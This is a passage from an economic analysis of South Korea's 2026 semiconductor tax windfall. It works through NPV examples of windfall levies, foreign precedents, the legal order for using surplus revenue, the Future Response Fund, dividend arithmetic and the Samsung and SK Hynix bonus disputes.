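Any plant with a net present value (NPV) above zero is worth building. The table shows how different taxes affect this plant's NPV, excluding the corporate tax the company already pays.

| Rule | Company's cost at the start | Left if prices are high | Left if prices are low | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tax, with or without a dividend from existing revenue | 100 | 180 | 60 | +9.1 |
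| 30% levy on the gain, only when prices are high | 100 | 156 | 60 | −1.8 |
| 30% tax on all returns, with 30% of the cost refunded at once | 70 | 126 | 42 | +6.4 |
| 30% tax on returns above 110, with no help for losses | 100 | 159 | 60 | −0.5 |

The levy takes 24 of the 80 won the company makes when prices are high, though part of that gain was compensation for the risk of losing 40 won. The average return falls from 120 to 108 won, below the 110 investors need, so the company doesn't build.

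With the refund, the state pays 30 won of the cost and later takes 30% of whatever comes back. The company's stake is 30% smaller, and so is its NPV, which falls from 9.1 to 6.4. Since 70% of a positive number is still positive, a worthwhile plant is still worth building under this tax. Norway taxes its oil companies in roughly this way. The refund also answers Lee Woo-young's question about losses, because the state bears 30% of them. Prompt payment matters, though, because if the company had to wait a year for its 30 won, the NPV would be 3.6.

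The plant still narrowly fails in the last row, even though the tax seems to be a fair one on rent, since it exempts the 10% return that investors require. The plant fails because the state takes a share of the very good outcome and none of the bad one. If the state also paid the company 30% of any shortfall below 110 won, the NPV would be +6.4 again.

South Korea's ordinary corporate tax gives companies only partial relief for losses. A company can deduct a loss from its profits over the following 15 years, but the unused loss earns no interest, and a large company can use past losses to offset no more than 80% of a year's profit.

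Mere talk of a levy could also do harm. On the same numbers, if investors think there is a chance *q* that the state will impose the 30% levy when prices are high, the plant's NPV falls by 10.9 × *q*. This plant remains worth building until they consider the levy 83% likely. A weaker plant with an NPV of 2 stops being worth building under the same levy once they put the chance above 18%. Loose talk about excess profits could therefore stop marginal projects, though it is unlikely to stop the best ones.

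### What happened when other countries taxed windfalls

In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, Britain introduced the Energy Profits Levy, an extra tax on North Sea oil and gas producers that was meant to be temporary.

| From | Levy | All taxes on profit | Tax saved per £100 invested | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | £91.25 | December 2025 |
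| January 2023 | 35% | 75% | £91.40 | March 2028 |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% | £84.25 | March 2030 |

On paper, the levy encouraged investment. At first, a company could deduct 180% of its spending on new production from its profit subject to the levy. Together with older reliefs, this meant that a company with enough profit recovered more than £91 of every £100 it invested, while a company without enough profit had to wait for the relief.

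Producers nevertheless blamed the levy for investing less. TotalEnergies cut its planned British investment for 2023 by a quarter. Harbour Energy made $2.5 billion before tax in 2022 but $8 million after tax, mostly because it had to record future levy payments at once. It then cut jobs in Britain and expanded abroad. The American company APA said it would stop producing in the North Sea by the end of 2029. Britain's fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expected the 2024 changes to reduce the industry's capital spending by about a quarter.

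These are companies' explanations and a forecast, so they don't measure the levy's effect. North Sea output had been falling for two decades, energy prices dropped after 2022, and the government elected in 2024 had promised not to license new fields. Norway's combined rate is also 78%, but it has been the same since 1992 and comes with cash refunds for losses. British producers faced three different rates and four end dates in under three years. In November 2025 the government announced that a permanent charge on revenue when prices are high would follow the levy.

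Italy's bank tax of 2023 was a much bigger surprise. On the evening of 7 August, the government announced a 40% tax on part of the increase in banks' net interest income, the difference between what they earn on loans and pay on deposits. The next day, shares in Intesa Sanpaolo fell almost 9% and those in UniCredit about 6%. That night the finance ministry said it would cap the tax at 0.1% of a bank's assets, and the shares recovered much of the loss. Parliament later let banks avoid the tax by putting two and a half times what they owed into reserves. The large banks did so, and the state collected almost none of the roughly €3 billion it had hoped for.

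The episode shows how costly a badly prepared announcement can be, but it provides little evidence about investment, because nobody has shown that Italian banks lent less as a result. It does support the suspicion that governments seek more money from an industry once they have identified it as a source, since Italy's 2026 budget raised a regional business tax on banks and insurers by two percentage points.

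Researchers know more about the American windfall profit tax on oil, which ran from 1980 to 1988. Despite its name, it taxed each barrel's price above a set base, so it ignored most of a producer's costs. The Congressional Research Service estimated that it reduced domestic oil production by 1.2% to 8% from 1980 to 1986. In *Taxes and US Oil Production* (2018), Nirupama Rao used records of individual wells in California and found that a 10% fall in the after-tax price reduced output by about 3–4%. The government had expected gross revenue of $393 billion but collected about $80 billion because oil prices fell.

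Unlike the owner of an old oil well, the owner of a memory plant would probably keep running it under a tax on profit. Any damage would come from plants that companies never build, and nobody can count those directly. The British and American cases make such damage plausible, but we can't infer from them how large it would be in South Korea.

### Could the chip makers build somewhere else?

A tax that leaves a plant worth building can still change where a company builds it. Suppose the plant in the example would have an NPV of 8 in Texas and 9.1 in Korea, so the company chooses Korea. If Korea then introduces the 30% tax with a refund, the Korean plant's NPV falls to 6.4. The plant is still worth building there, but the company chooses Texas. In *Taxes and the Location of Production* (1998), Michael Devereux and Rachel Griffith found that American companies choosing between European countries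 responded to the average tax on a profitable project, which fits this reasoning.

Moving production abroad would be hard for a memory maker. A new plant needs thousands of experienced engineers and suppliers who can repair or adjust machines quickly, and Samsung and SK Hynix already have both in Korea. Samsung's plants in Texas make processors rather than memory, and SK Hynix planned its Indiana plant for packaging memory chips, so neither could simply expand an existing American memory factory.

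China is the obvious alternative because, as Koh notes, a substantial share of Korean memory capacity is already there. But American export controls restrict the chip-making equipment that the companies can bring in. The United States ended their standing permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with a licence for 2026, and the Netherlands does not allow the most advanced machines for printing circuits to be exported to China. South Korean law also protects advanced memory technology as a "national core technology", and companies need government approval to export it if public research money helped to develop it.

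Trade and tax policies would draw South Korean investment abroad even without a dividend. Under a trade deal with Washington, South Korea agreed to $350 billion of investment in the United States, and the law implementing the deal took effect in June. Semiconductors are among the industries covered, according to Samil PwC's *3,500억 달러 대미투자의 본질* (2026). The United States also offers a tax credit worth 35% of the cost of a chip plant if construction starts by the end of 2026.

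The global minimum tax limits what companies can gain from low-tax countries. It applies to groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, and South Korea has enforced it since 2024. If a country taxed Samsung's local profit at 5%, South Korea could collect roughly another 10% to reach the 15% minimum. The rule exempts a basic return on wages and machinery, so it constrains a chip plant less than an office that holds patents. Governments can also still compete for investment by offering cash grants. In January 2026, countries agreed to exempt American groups from much of the system, so Samsung faces rules that its American rival Micron largely avoids.

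Korean companies have not visibly shifted investment away from Korea so far. On 30 June, seven weeks after Kim's essay and a month after the labour minister's appeal, Samsung and SK appeared with President Lee to announce their plans. Nam (2026), in *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge*, puts their combined commitment to chips and AI infrastructure at 4,755 trillion won. That is about 11 times what the two chip makers earned in the first nine months of the year, so it must depend heavily on future profits. Companies also have reasons to announce large figures when they appear with a president. Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026) mentions about 957 trillion won of private investment in three large projects, for which the government promised special zones and lighter regulation. The companies' pledges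 are weak evidence that plants will open, but they count against the claim that talk of sharing profits had already driven the companies away.

### Jeong Seung-il's plan to suspend the tax credits

South Korea already pays chip makers to build at home, mainly by reducing their tax. The special credit for strategic chip plants began in 2021 at 6% of a large company's spending, and lawmakers raised it to 8%, then 15%, and in 2025 to 20%. Large companies can also claim 30–40% of their chip research spending. Critics called the credits a gift to big business from the start. A defender quoted in Asia Business Daily replied that more than 200 small and medium-sized firms would benefit too. The state also supports the industry in other ways, including a special account of about 2 trillion won described in KDI's July issue.

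The credit can outweigh the tax on a new plant. South Korea's top national corporate tax rate is 25%, after the National Assembly passed a one-percentage-point increase in December 2025 (KPMG, 2025). At that rate, the plant in the example has an NPV of +4.5 if the company can deduct a loss from its other profits. A 20% credit raises the NPV to +24.5, compared with +9.1 in a country with no tax.

The economist Jeong Seung-il proposed suspending the credits for as long as the boom lasts. He spoke on 23 July at a forum that a committee under the prime minister held with the two main union federations. According to *반도체 초과 이익 "국민에게 일부 직접 환원해야"* (정, 2026), he argued that the state should reconsider incentives when companies have ample money to invest. He would spend the savings on training, basic science, industrial infrastructure, and technology at firms that supply materials, parts and equipment.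 His plan does not include a dividend, although the savings could pay for one.

Jeong has a good point about waste. In a shortage, companies would build many of their plants without help, and a credit for those plants is a transfer to shareholders. The credit is also poorly timed, because it reduces a tax bill and is therefore most useful in years of high profit. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix owed corporate tax for 2023 because of their losses, so the credit could not help them immediately. Suspending the credit would save the state up to 10 trillion won for every 50 trillion won of qualifying investment.

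One objection is that a temporary suspension rewards delay. In the example, the plant is worth 4.5 if the company builds now without the credit. If the company expects the credit to return in a year and the plant's prospects to stay the same, waiting is worth 22.3. Companies that wait during a shortage miss high prices, which weakens the effect, but they would still have a reason to postpone plants that the country wants soon. The state could avoid most of this delay by reducing the credit permanently, or by letting companies keep it for plants they had already started.

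The trigger is another problem, because someone would have to declare when the boom began and when it ended, and companies plan plants years before they know what memory will sell for. The United States has just raised its credit to 35%, and an investor may not choose to build in Korea for a credit that disappears when business is good. The company would lose support in good years and bear its own losses in bad ones, which is the same asymmetry as in the levy on successful plants.

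Eleven days after Jeong spoke, the government moved in the opposite direction, announcing a tax plan with a new credit for producing certain goods in South Korea. Samil PwC's *2026년 세제개편안* (2026) lists semiconductors among the six fields covered. *Tax Incentives for 'Domestic Production' Too… Which Stocks Will Benefit?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the credit would depend on how much a company produces in the country, and names Samsung among the companies that investors expected to benefit. Paying for production rather than construction gives companies a reason to keep plants running at home, but it also increases state support when the industry is already busy.

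### What happens when the revenue falls?

Even if a dividend requires no new tax today, investors may expect one later. Paying every resident 1 million won a year would cost about 52 trillion won. The government expects around 125 trillion won of corporate tax from Samsung and SK Hynix in 2027, according to *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026). If a slump cut that by two thirds, the dividend would cost more than the two companies paid in corporate tax. The government would then have to reduce a payment that voters had come to expect, borrow, cut other spending or raise taxes, and companies that had recently made record profits would be obvious candidates for a tax increase.

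Events in the months after Kim's essay give this fear some support. President Lee had dismissed reports of a plan to share out companies' excess profits. But by mid-June, Jung reports, he had told The Economist that such a policy might require an overhaul of the tax system, and that using part of the excess profits for a form of basic income could be "one of the very useful policy options". Later that month, the basic income campaigner Oh Jun-ho proposed a fund financed by extra tax revenue and other gains from chips. He then wrote, Nam reports, that the debate should "go beyond additional tax revenue" to the industry's overall profits, and mentioned proposals for public shareholdings and higher taxes on the largest companies. An industry official told Nam that such calls could weaken the incentive to invest.

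By contrast, the government's August plan offered chip makers a new credit, and the labour minister said that the state had neither the authority nor the intention to interfere by force in companies' legitimate profits. An earlier profit-sharing proposal was also softened. In 2011, Chung Un-chan proposed that large companies share profits above their targets with suppliers, but resistance from business and within the government turned the idea into a voluntary scheme with incentives, according to *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall* (Jo, 2026).

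If a dividend raised investors' estimate of the chance of a 30% levy from 10% to 30%, the NPV of the plant in the earlier example would fall by about 2.2, from 8.0 to 5.8. The company would still build that plant, but it would drop plans for one that was barely worth building before. A country with many such marginal plants could lose a noticeable amount of investment. These percentages are guesses, and a dividend might not change investors' estimate at all.

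The form of the payment would affect how much pressure builds up. A fixed sum leaves a funding gap whenever revenue falls, while a fixed share of revenue shrinks automatically and a payment based on a fund's average returns changes more slowly. The ruling party's "K-Bonus" would create less of an obligation if it were paid only once. In early December the party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, said it could go into a supplementary budget, according to Kim's report in The Korea Times. But Alaska's experience suggests that voters and legislators can end up arguing over any payment every year.

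A dividend could also protect chip makers, much as Governor Hammond hoped Alaska's dividend would protect the state's Permanent Fund. If Koreans' payments rose and fell with the tax that Samsung and SK Hynix paid, voters would have a reason to oppose a tax so high that the companies built their next plant in Texas. But voters might just as easily support a higher tax because they expected bigger payments, especially if the loss of future plants was hard to see.

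## How much extra tax revenue is there, and what should it pay for?

South Korea expects to collect 478.6 trillion won of national tax in 2026, 63.2 trillion more than it assumed in its revised budget. Divided equally, the excess would give each resident a single payment of about 1.2 million won. If the state invested the excess and paid out only the return, each person would get less than 40,000 won a year. The government is instead putting most of the money into a new Future Response Fund, which will pay for industrial and social projects and keep a large reserve for years when revenue falls.

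### From 15 trillion won to 63 trillion

In mid-June the excess looked much smaller. 손 (2026), in *[사설] 올해 초과세수 15조 추정, 미래성장 재원으로 써야*, a Financial News editorial, put it at about 15 trillion won. The same day, 김 (2026), in *반도체·증시 호황에 초과 세수... 추경 전망보다 16조 더 걷힐듯*, calculated that revenue would reach about 431.5 trillion won, 16 trillion above the revised budget, if it kept growing for the rest of the year as fast as it had so far.

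That assumption missed the chip makers' biggest payment of the year. *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* (이, 2026) explains that large companies with a December year-end report their first-half profits at the end of August and can spread the tax over August and September. Corporate tax receipts through July were only 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier, but receipts through September were 51.9 trillion won higher, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026).

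The finance ministry published its new estimate on 30 September. The size of the "extra" depends on the starting point:

| Compared with | Trillion won | How far 478.6 trillion exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 373.9 | 104.7 |
| Original 2026 budget | 390.2 | 88.4 |
| Revised 2026 budget | 415.4 | 63.2 |

The rest of this section uses the last row, as officials do. Kim wrote his essay after the government had revised the budget, so that row is also the fairest measure of the money he had in mind.

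The estimate looks reachable. The government collected 47.1 trillion won in October, up 14.6% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits* (2026). That brought the ten-month total to 432.1 trillion, so it needs another 46.5 trillion in November and December to meet the estimate. It collected about 43.2 trillion in the same two months of 2025, so growth of less than 8% would be enough.

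It is harder to tell how much of this comes from Samsung and SK Hynix. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) reports that the ministry expects 136.4 trillion won of corporate tax, about 52 trillion more than in 2025. That rise is half of the total increase, but it covers every company in the country. In August, Jun's *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (2026) reported that the two chip makers' earnings would add more than $35 billion, or roughly 47 trillion won, to state revenue. The boom also raises other taxes. Chip engineers pay income tax on their bonuses, Samsung's shareholders pay it on a special dividend, and taxes linked to share trading rose by 17.8 trillion won in the first nine months.

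A larger sum is due in 2027, when companies pay the rest of the tax on their 2026 profits. The government forecasts 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax revenue that year (김, 2026, *'삼전닉스' 잘나가니 법인세도 '껑충'···내년 216조원, 소득세 추월*). Corporate tax would exceed income tax for the first time since 2012 and make up 37.1% of all national tax. More than half of it would come from the two chip makers.

### Who gets a surplus under Korean law

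South Korea already has rules for excess tax revenue. Money the state hasn't spent by the end of the year goes into a settlement surplus, and the National Finance Act fixes the order in which it is used. 김 and 최 (2026) set out the main steps in *반도체 호황에도 투자는 후순위…'초과세수 활용' 손질 시급*. Local governments and education offices come first, because separate laws entitle them to fixed percentages of internal taxes, which include income tax, corporate tax and VAT but not customs duties. At least 30% of the remainder then goes to a fund that repays the cost of rescuing banks after the 1997 financial crisis, and at least 30% of what is left goes towards other government debt. The government can then use the rest for a supplementary budget or carry it into the next year.

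Of the 63.2 trillion won, 56.2 trillion is internal tax. If all of that had ended up in the surplus, the legal minimums would have divided it like this:

| Order | Claim | Out of 100 won | Out of 56.2 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local governments, 19.24% | 19.2 | 10.8 |
| 1 | Education offices, 20.79% | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| 2 | Bank-rescue repayment, 30% of the remainder | 18.0 | 10.1 |
| 3 | Other debt, 30% of what is then left | 12.6 | 7.1 |
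| 4 | Supplementary budget or next year | 29.4 | 16.5 |

So less than a third, about 320,000 won per resident, would have been available for a dividend. The last boom followed this pattern, with the main budget account running a surplus of 18 trillion won for 2021. More than 11 trillion of that went to local governments and schools, and about 1.3 trillion repaid government debt.

South Korea's education grant is tied to tax revenue. Critics point out that it rises automatically with revenue even though the country has fewer and fewer children, but schools also lose money when revenue falls short. If a dividend took their share of the extra revenue in good years, they would still bear the cuts in bad years.

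The government could pay a one-off dividend out of the final 16.5 trillion won without changing these rules. The National Assembly would have to pass a supplementary budget, which the law allows only in circumstances such as war, a major disaster, a recession or mass unemployment. Supporters would have to argue that weak household demand qualifies, even in a year of record exports.

To fund a bigger payment, lawmakers would need to amend the National Finance Act to reduce the share for debt, or the two grant laws to reduce the share for local governments and schools. In 2024 Park Dae-chul, a lawmaker in the conservative People Power Party, introduced a bill to increase the debt share instead, raising the minimum for repayment from 30% to 50%. A permanent dividend would also need its own law to set out who qualifies and how to calculate the payment.

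### "Additional" revenue and the Future Response Fund

On 6 July the government and the ruling Democratic Party announced a fund that would use "additional" tax revenue from the chip boom, partly for three industrial "mega projects". The main opposition People Power Party objected that the legal term is "excess" revenue and that the government had invented a new one. It called this wordplay that undermined fiscal principles, according to 뉴스핌's *與, 반도체 '추가세수'로 미래대응기금 조성* (2026).

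Additional revenue, which English reports also call "windfall revenue", is tax above its long-term trend rather than above the budget forecast, as the budget ministry explains in The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The government calculates the trend from the past ten years. Suppose next year's trend is 400 won, the budget forecasts 560, and the state collects 580. The additional revenue is 160 won, which the government can set aside before the year begins. Excess revenue, the amount collected above the forecast, is 20 won, which the government discovers only as the money comes in.

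The new measure is better economics because it doesn't drop to zero once forecasters expect the boom. Additional revenue still can't last forever, even if tax receipts stay high, because each boom year that enters the ten-year window raises the trend and shrinks the additional amount.

The opposition still had a point, because who gets the money depends on which term is used. Additional revenue is part of the planned budget and never reaches the surplus, so the rules on repaying debt don't apply to it. The government put additional revenue at 158.5 trillion won for 2027. At the usual percentages, local governments and education offices would be entitled to about 63 trillion won of that. The opposition complained that the fund would reduce local grants. The fund has its own accounts for regions and education, but the central government runs them and will spend about 19 trillion won from them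 in 2027.

The parties reached a budget deal on 2 December, the constitutional deadline. According to *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나* (조, 2026), the opposition had wanted debt repaid first and feared that the fund would weaken parliament's control over spending. It accepted the fund in return for limits. The government can change the fund's spending plans by up to 20% without a vote, instead of the 30% it had wanted, and may use spare money to repay government bonds. The Assembly passed the act creating the fund that night by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions, as reported in 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026).

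The fund therefore has a legal basis and a budget, but it does not start work until 2027. Officials are preparing to transfer the money. They expect it to open with 201.5 trillion won, made up of the 162.3 trillion they proposed in September and 39.2 trillion of excess revenue from 2026. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, gives the planned spending for the first year:

| Account | Spending in 2027, trillion won |
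|---|---|
| Growth industries | 13.7 |
| Regions | 9.8 |
| Education and talent | 9.0 |
| Young people | 6.4 |
| Total | 39.0 |

Another 129.2 trillion won goes into the reserve. None of the four accounts has an obvious place for a payment to every citizen, so paying a dividend from the fund would probably require amending its act. The government had planned to use the fund to pay for a child allowance and grants to couples who marry or have a baby, but the Assembly moved these cash benefits, along with about eight other projects, to the ordinary budget and other funds.

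But the Assembly has also drawn on the reserve for other purposes. It added a net 4.1 trillion won to the 2027 budget, including money for childcare and small allowances, and paid for the increase from the reserve rather than by borrowing. Lawmakers who wanted a dividend could try to fund it the same way.

### What each resident would get

Suppose S is the sum available, N is the population and r is the yearly return after inflation. Then

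one payment = S ÷ N

yearly payment = r × S ÷ N

The second formula leaves the original sum untouched, so the payments can continue indefinitely if the return holds up. With 51.7 million residents and a return of 3%, the figures are:

| Money | Trillion won | One payment, won | Yearly payment, won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess revenue, June estimate | 15 | 290,000 | 8,700 |
| Excess revenue, September estimate | 63.2 | 1,220,000 | 36,700 |
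| Reserve of the Future Response Fund | 129.2 | 2,500,000 | 75,000 |
| The entire fund | 201.5 | 3,900,000 | 117,000 |

The figures in the first two rows are upper limits because they don't subtract what local governments and the other claimants in the legal order would receive. Even so, a family of four would get only about 147,000 won a year from the entire 2026 excess, which might cover a couple of trips to the supermarket.

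To pay everyone 1 million won a year at the same return, the state would need about 1,720 trillion won, more than eight times what the fund will have. South Korea would have to save the proceeds of many such booms, or of a very long one. A one-off payment is large enough for people to notice, but it uses up the money. This is the main trade-off in the national dividend, and Kim's essay doesn't resolve it.

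### Four uses for the same money

The state could spend the 63.2 trillion won in many ways, but most proposals fall under one of these headings:

| Use | Benefit | Main risk | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash now | 1.22 million won each within months | Higher prices, and pressure to repeat it | Everyone, with the most help relative to income for the poor |
| Fund that pays dividends | About 36,700 won each a year | Market losses, or a later government spending the capital | Everyone, including future generations |
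| Industrial investment | Possibly higher wages and tax revenue later | Bad projects and more dependence on chips | Chosen industries and regions first |
| Debt reduction | Lower interest costs and more room to borrow in a slump | Missing a better use of the money | Future taxpayers |

#### Cash while household demand is weak

The Bank of Korea estimates that the chip boom will create 576 trillion won of extra value in 2026, of which 328 trillion goes to companies, 177 trillion to the government and only 41 trillion to households. 전자신문's *'반도체 호황' 삼전닉스 덕에 '더 걷힌 세금'* (2026) reports that Kim Min-seok, the ruling party's leader, used these figures to argue for a national dividend. Cash could pass on some of the government's share quickly, and it would reach people who haven't benefited from chip bonuses or rising share prices. A payment of 1.22 million won is 10% of a year's income for someone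 who earns 12.2 million, and 1% for someone who earns 122 million.

The dividend is less certain to revive shops and restaurants. Financial News' June editorial said that an earlier payment to the whole population, costing more than 10 trillion won, had failed to raise domestic demand, but it gave no figures. The Korea Development Institute found that the emergency payments households received in 2020 raised card sales by about 26–36% of the money paid out, because people used the rest for things they would have bought anyway. At that rate, a dividend of 63.2 trillion won would add perhaps 16 to 23 trillion won of spending. The comparison is rough, since the 2020 payments came during a pandemic and people had to spend them within a few months.

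People use the part they don't spend to pay off credit cards or add to their savings, which helps them even if it doesn't increase businesses' sales. But a government that mainly wants to raise demand would get more for its money by paying people who are short of cash. At the same cost, it could give 2.4 million won to each person in the poorer half of the population, though the payment would then no longer be a dividend for all citizens.

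Inflation is a reasonable worry, although the danger depends on where people spend. A half-empty restaurant can serve more meals at the same price, but a landlord with one flat and ten applicants will probably raise the rent. The payment would total around 2% of a year's national output, and if households behaved as they did in 2020, the increase in spending would be well under 1%. That is unlikely to cause a surge in prices by itself. If inflation were already high, though, the payment would make it worse, and the central bank might keep interest rates higher to offset it, which would hurt families with mortgages.

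#### A fund that pays dividends

On 25 June 이데일리 reported a proposal to put excess revenue into a "dividend-type sovereign wealth fund", which would invest the money and pay citizens from it. The basic income campaigner Oh Jun-ho called for a similar fund that month. Such a fund would even out payments between good and bad years, as Alaska's former formula did.

The fund's weakness is its small payment of 36,700 won a year. The poorest households would wait years for the fund to grow while the state held money that could help them now. A future government could also spend the capital, especially if voters saw little benefit in the yearly payment. Larger payments would win more support for the fund but leave less in it to grow.

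If the fund held many Samsung and SK Hynix shares, a slump in the memory-chip market would cut the dividend in the same year that it cut tax revenue, wages and house prices around the plants. Holding foreign shares and bonds, as Norway's fund does, would spread that risk. But it would also do less for Korean companies, so politicians would face constant pressure to invest at home.

The Future Response Fund already has the first half of this design, an invested reserve. The reserve is more than twice the 2026 excess. Paying out 3% of it each year would cost 3.9 trillion won, about a tenth of what the fund plans to spend on projects in 2027.

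#### Industrial investment

The government prefers to invest. On 30 May the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, predicted the excess would keep growing and said much of it should go into the foundations of future growth. Financial News' editorial agreed, arguing that private companies alone can't match foreign state support and that South Korea should act while it has the money. *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget* (Yi, 2026) reports that the 2027 budget President Lee presented in November included 13.8 trillion won for ten strategic technologies, in addition to the 21.3 trillion for AI and the mega projects.

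A good project can be worth more than any other use of the money. If spending 10 trillion won on power lines lets companies open plants two years sooner, wages and tax revenue could repay the cost several times over. But it is hard to find 39 trillion won of good projects in a few months. 이 reports that the government's budget proposal gave 125 of the fund's 131 spending projects at least as much as the ministries had requested. This is probably because officials had a lot of money to place and little reason to refuse anyone, which is also how Kim described the previous boom, although the ministries may have submitted unusually good plans.

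Investing tax revenue from chips in chips and AI also increases South Korea's already worrying dependence on the industry. If demand for AI hardware fell, the country would lose tax revenue and investment returns at the same time. Projects such as electricity grids and training carry less of this risk than subsidies for one industry, because they are useful whatever happens to memory prices.

#### Debt reduction

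The government is still borrowing despite the boom. In the first nine months of 2026 it ran a deficit of 32 trillion won, excluding the social security funds, which collect money now for future pensions. Central government debt was 1,369.4 trillion won at the end of September, or about 26.5 million won per resident. 김 (2026), in *9월까지 국세수입 385조…법인세만 52조 급증*, reports that the debt had grown by more than 100 trillion won since the end of 2025. Using all the excess tax revenue to repay debt would reduce it by less than 5%.

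The return from repaying debt is the interest the state no longer pays. If government bonds cost 3.5% a year and inflation is 2%, the real cost is 1.5%, so repaying 63.2 trillion won would save about 0.95 trillion won a year in real terms, or 18,300 won per resident. A fund that earned 3% after inflation would make twice as much, but that return would depend on markets, while the interest saving is certain.

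Some experts complain that the Future Response Fund builds up savings with borrowed money, 박 (2026) reports in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*. Others consider the December compromise reasonable. Holding both savings and debt can make sense, much as a family with a mortgage keeps some cash for emergencies. The state can draw on a reserve quickly in a slump, without having to sell bonds when investors are nervous. But a reserve of 129.2 trillion won is also easier to spend on something popular than money already used to repay debt.

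### What happens if the money stops

The case for each use depends on how long the extra revenue lasts. The National Assembly Budget Office, which advises lawmakers, expects revenue to exceed its long-term trend by 167.8 trillion won in 2027 and to stay above the trend in 2028, but not in 2029 or 2030. If it is right, the new fund will have income for two years and then none for at least two.

At 39 trillion won a year, the reserve of 129.2 trillion won could pay for the fund's projects for a little over three years, even without further income. An annual dividend of 1 million won per resident would use it up in two and a half years. After that, as 임 notes, the cost of continuing programmes could fall on the ordinary budget or on other funds. The child allowance already carries this risk, because families will expect it every year and the fund no longer pays for it.

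South Korea's tax revenue can fall quickly. It dropped from a record 395.9 trillion won in 2022 to 344.1 trillion in 2023, which was 56.4 trillion less than the budget had assumed. In 2024 revenue fell short of the budget by another 30.8 trillion. The government covered much of the gap by drawing on other public funds and passing less money to local governments and schools.

Together the two shortfalls came to 87.2 trillion won, nearly as much as the 88.4 trillion by which 2026 revenue will exceed the original budget. The spring supplementary budget had already committed 25.2 trillion of this excess. If a government paid out all its unexpected revenue as dividends, it would have no savings to cover shortfalls. This favours putting most of the 2026 excess into the reserve or debt repayment, at least until the state has made up for the last slump. The government could still make a modest cash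 payment if household demand weakens further, preferably to people who would spend it.

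## Do workers, suppliers and people who supply data have a stronger claim?

Employees of Samsung and SK Hynix have already won a share of the profits from the chip boom by bargaining with their employers, and for many of them that share is worth hundreds of times what a national dividend could pay. Workers at the companies' suppliers helped make the same chips but have much less bargaining power. People who supply data have a reasonable claim against AI developers, but President Lee's "data dividend" would mostly reward them for choosing a Korean service.

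### The Samsung pay dispute

Kim posted his essay during a pay dispute at Samsung Electronics, which helps explain why so many people took it for a plan to share profits. The company's largest union wanted 15% of operating profit for bonuses and threatened to strike amid a worldwide memory chip shortage.

The union was comparing Samsung with SK Hynix, which had agreed in September 2025 to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses every year for ten years and to remove the cap on individual payments. Breeze in Flow reports that each employee's bonus for 2025 was 2,964% of base salary. The formula counts a twentieth of annual pay as "base salary", so someone earning 100 million won a year was awarded 148.2 million, 80% of it at once and the rest over two years. Samsung capped its main profit bonus at half of annual pay, or 50 million won for the same salary.

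Samsung and the union signed a tentative deal on 20 May. The company will put 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit into a special bonus pool if the division meets performance conditions. It will pay the bonus in shares, which 전자신문 described as a possible new standard for large companies whose unions keep demanding a fixed percentage of profit in cash. More than 70% of the votes cast were in favour, 뉴스핌 reported on 27 May, and the threat of a strike receded. The agreed formula gives 11.2 trillion won for the third quarter. The union's original demand, 15% of the whole company's profit, would have given 16.1 trillion.

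The deal split the union. Chip workers stood to receive up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). The union promised to bargain separately for the two divisions in future, but members left anyway. Membership fell from more than 76,000 during the talks to 58,270 by 4 June, less than half of Samsung's workforce, according to 김 (2026) in *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*. Smartphone staff had some reason to be angry, because Samsung's other businesses had earned enough to keep the company in profit during the chip division's slump in 2023.

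At SK Hynix, the dispute was over how much of workers' bonuses would be paid in cash and how much in shares. In August the company expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won for 2026, which would put 25 trillion won into the bonus pool for about 35,000 employees, or roughly 700 million won each (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). Production workers rejected an offer of 60% in shares and 40% in cash. In September they accepted an even split, with 57.08% in favour (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*).

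### Did the bonuses help the case for a dividend?

If the state paid out all of its excess tax revenue for 2026, each resident would get 1.2 million won. The average SK Hynix bonus would be more than 570 times that amount. People drew opposite conclusions from gaps like this.

Supporters of a wider dividend took the bonuses as evidence that a chip maker can give up about a tenth of its profit and still plan to expand. The bonuses also drew attention to the people who get nothing. Breeze in Flow points out that a teacher may live in the same housing market as a chip engineer without sharing in the boom. In Dongtan, a district south of Seoul popular with chip workers, flat prices rose 11.38% between January and late June, and the government brought in new restrictions on buyers. Breeze in Flow does not blame the bonuses for this rise, because prices moved differently in Icheon and Pyeongtaek,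 which have big chip plants.

Opponents saw the bonuses as one more claim on money that companies need for investment, as the Financial News editorial on excess profits argued. They could add that a bonus is pay that employees agree on with their employer and work for, while a citizen who has never worked for SK Hynix has no such agreement. The split among tens of thousands of Samsung employees also suggests that South Korea's 52 million people are unlikely to find it easier to agree on a fair division.

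Employees do share some of the risk, since Samsung's chip staff received no profit bonus for 2023. But they kept their salaries that year, so shareholders bore most of the "excess losses" that Lee Woo-young asked about.

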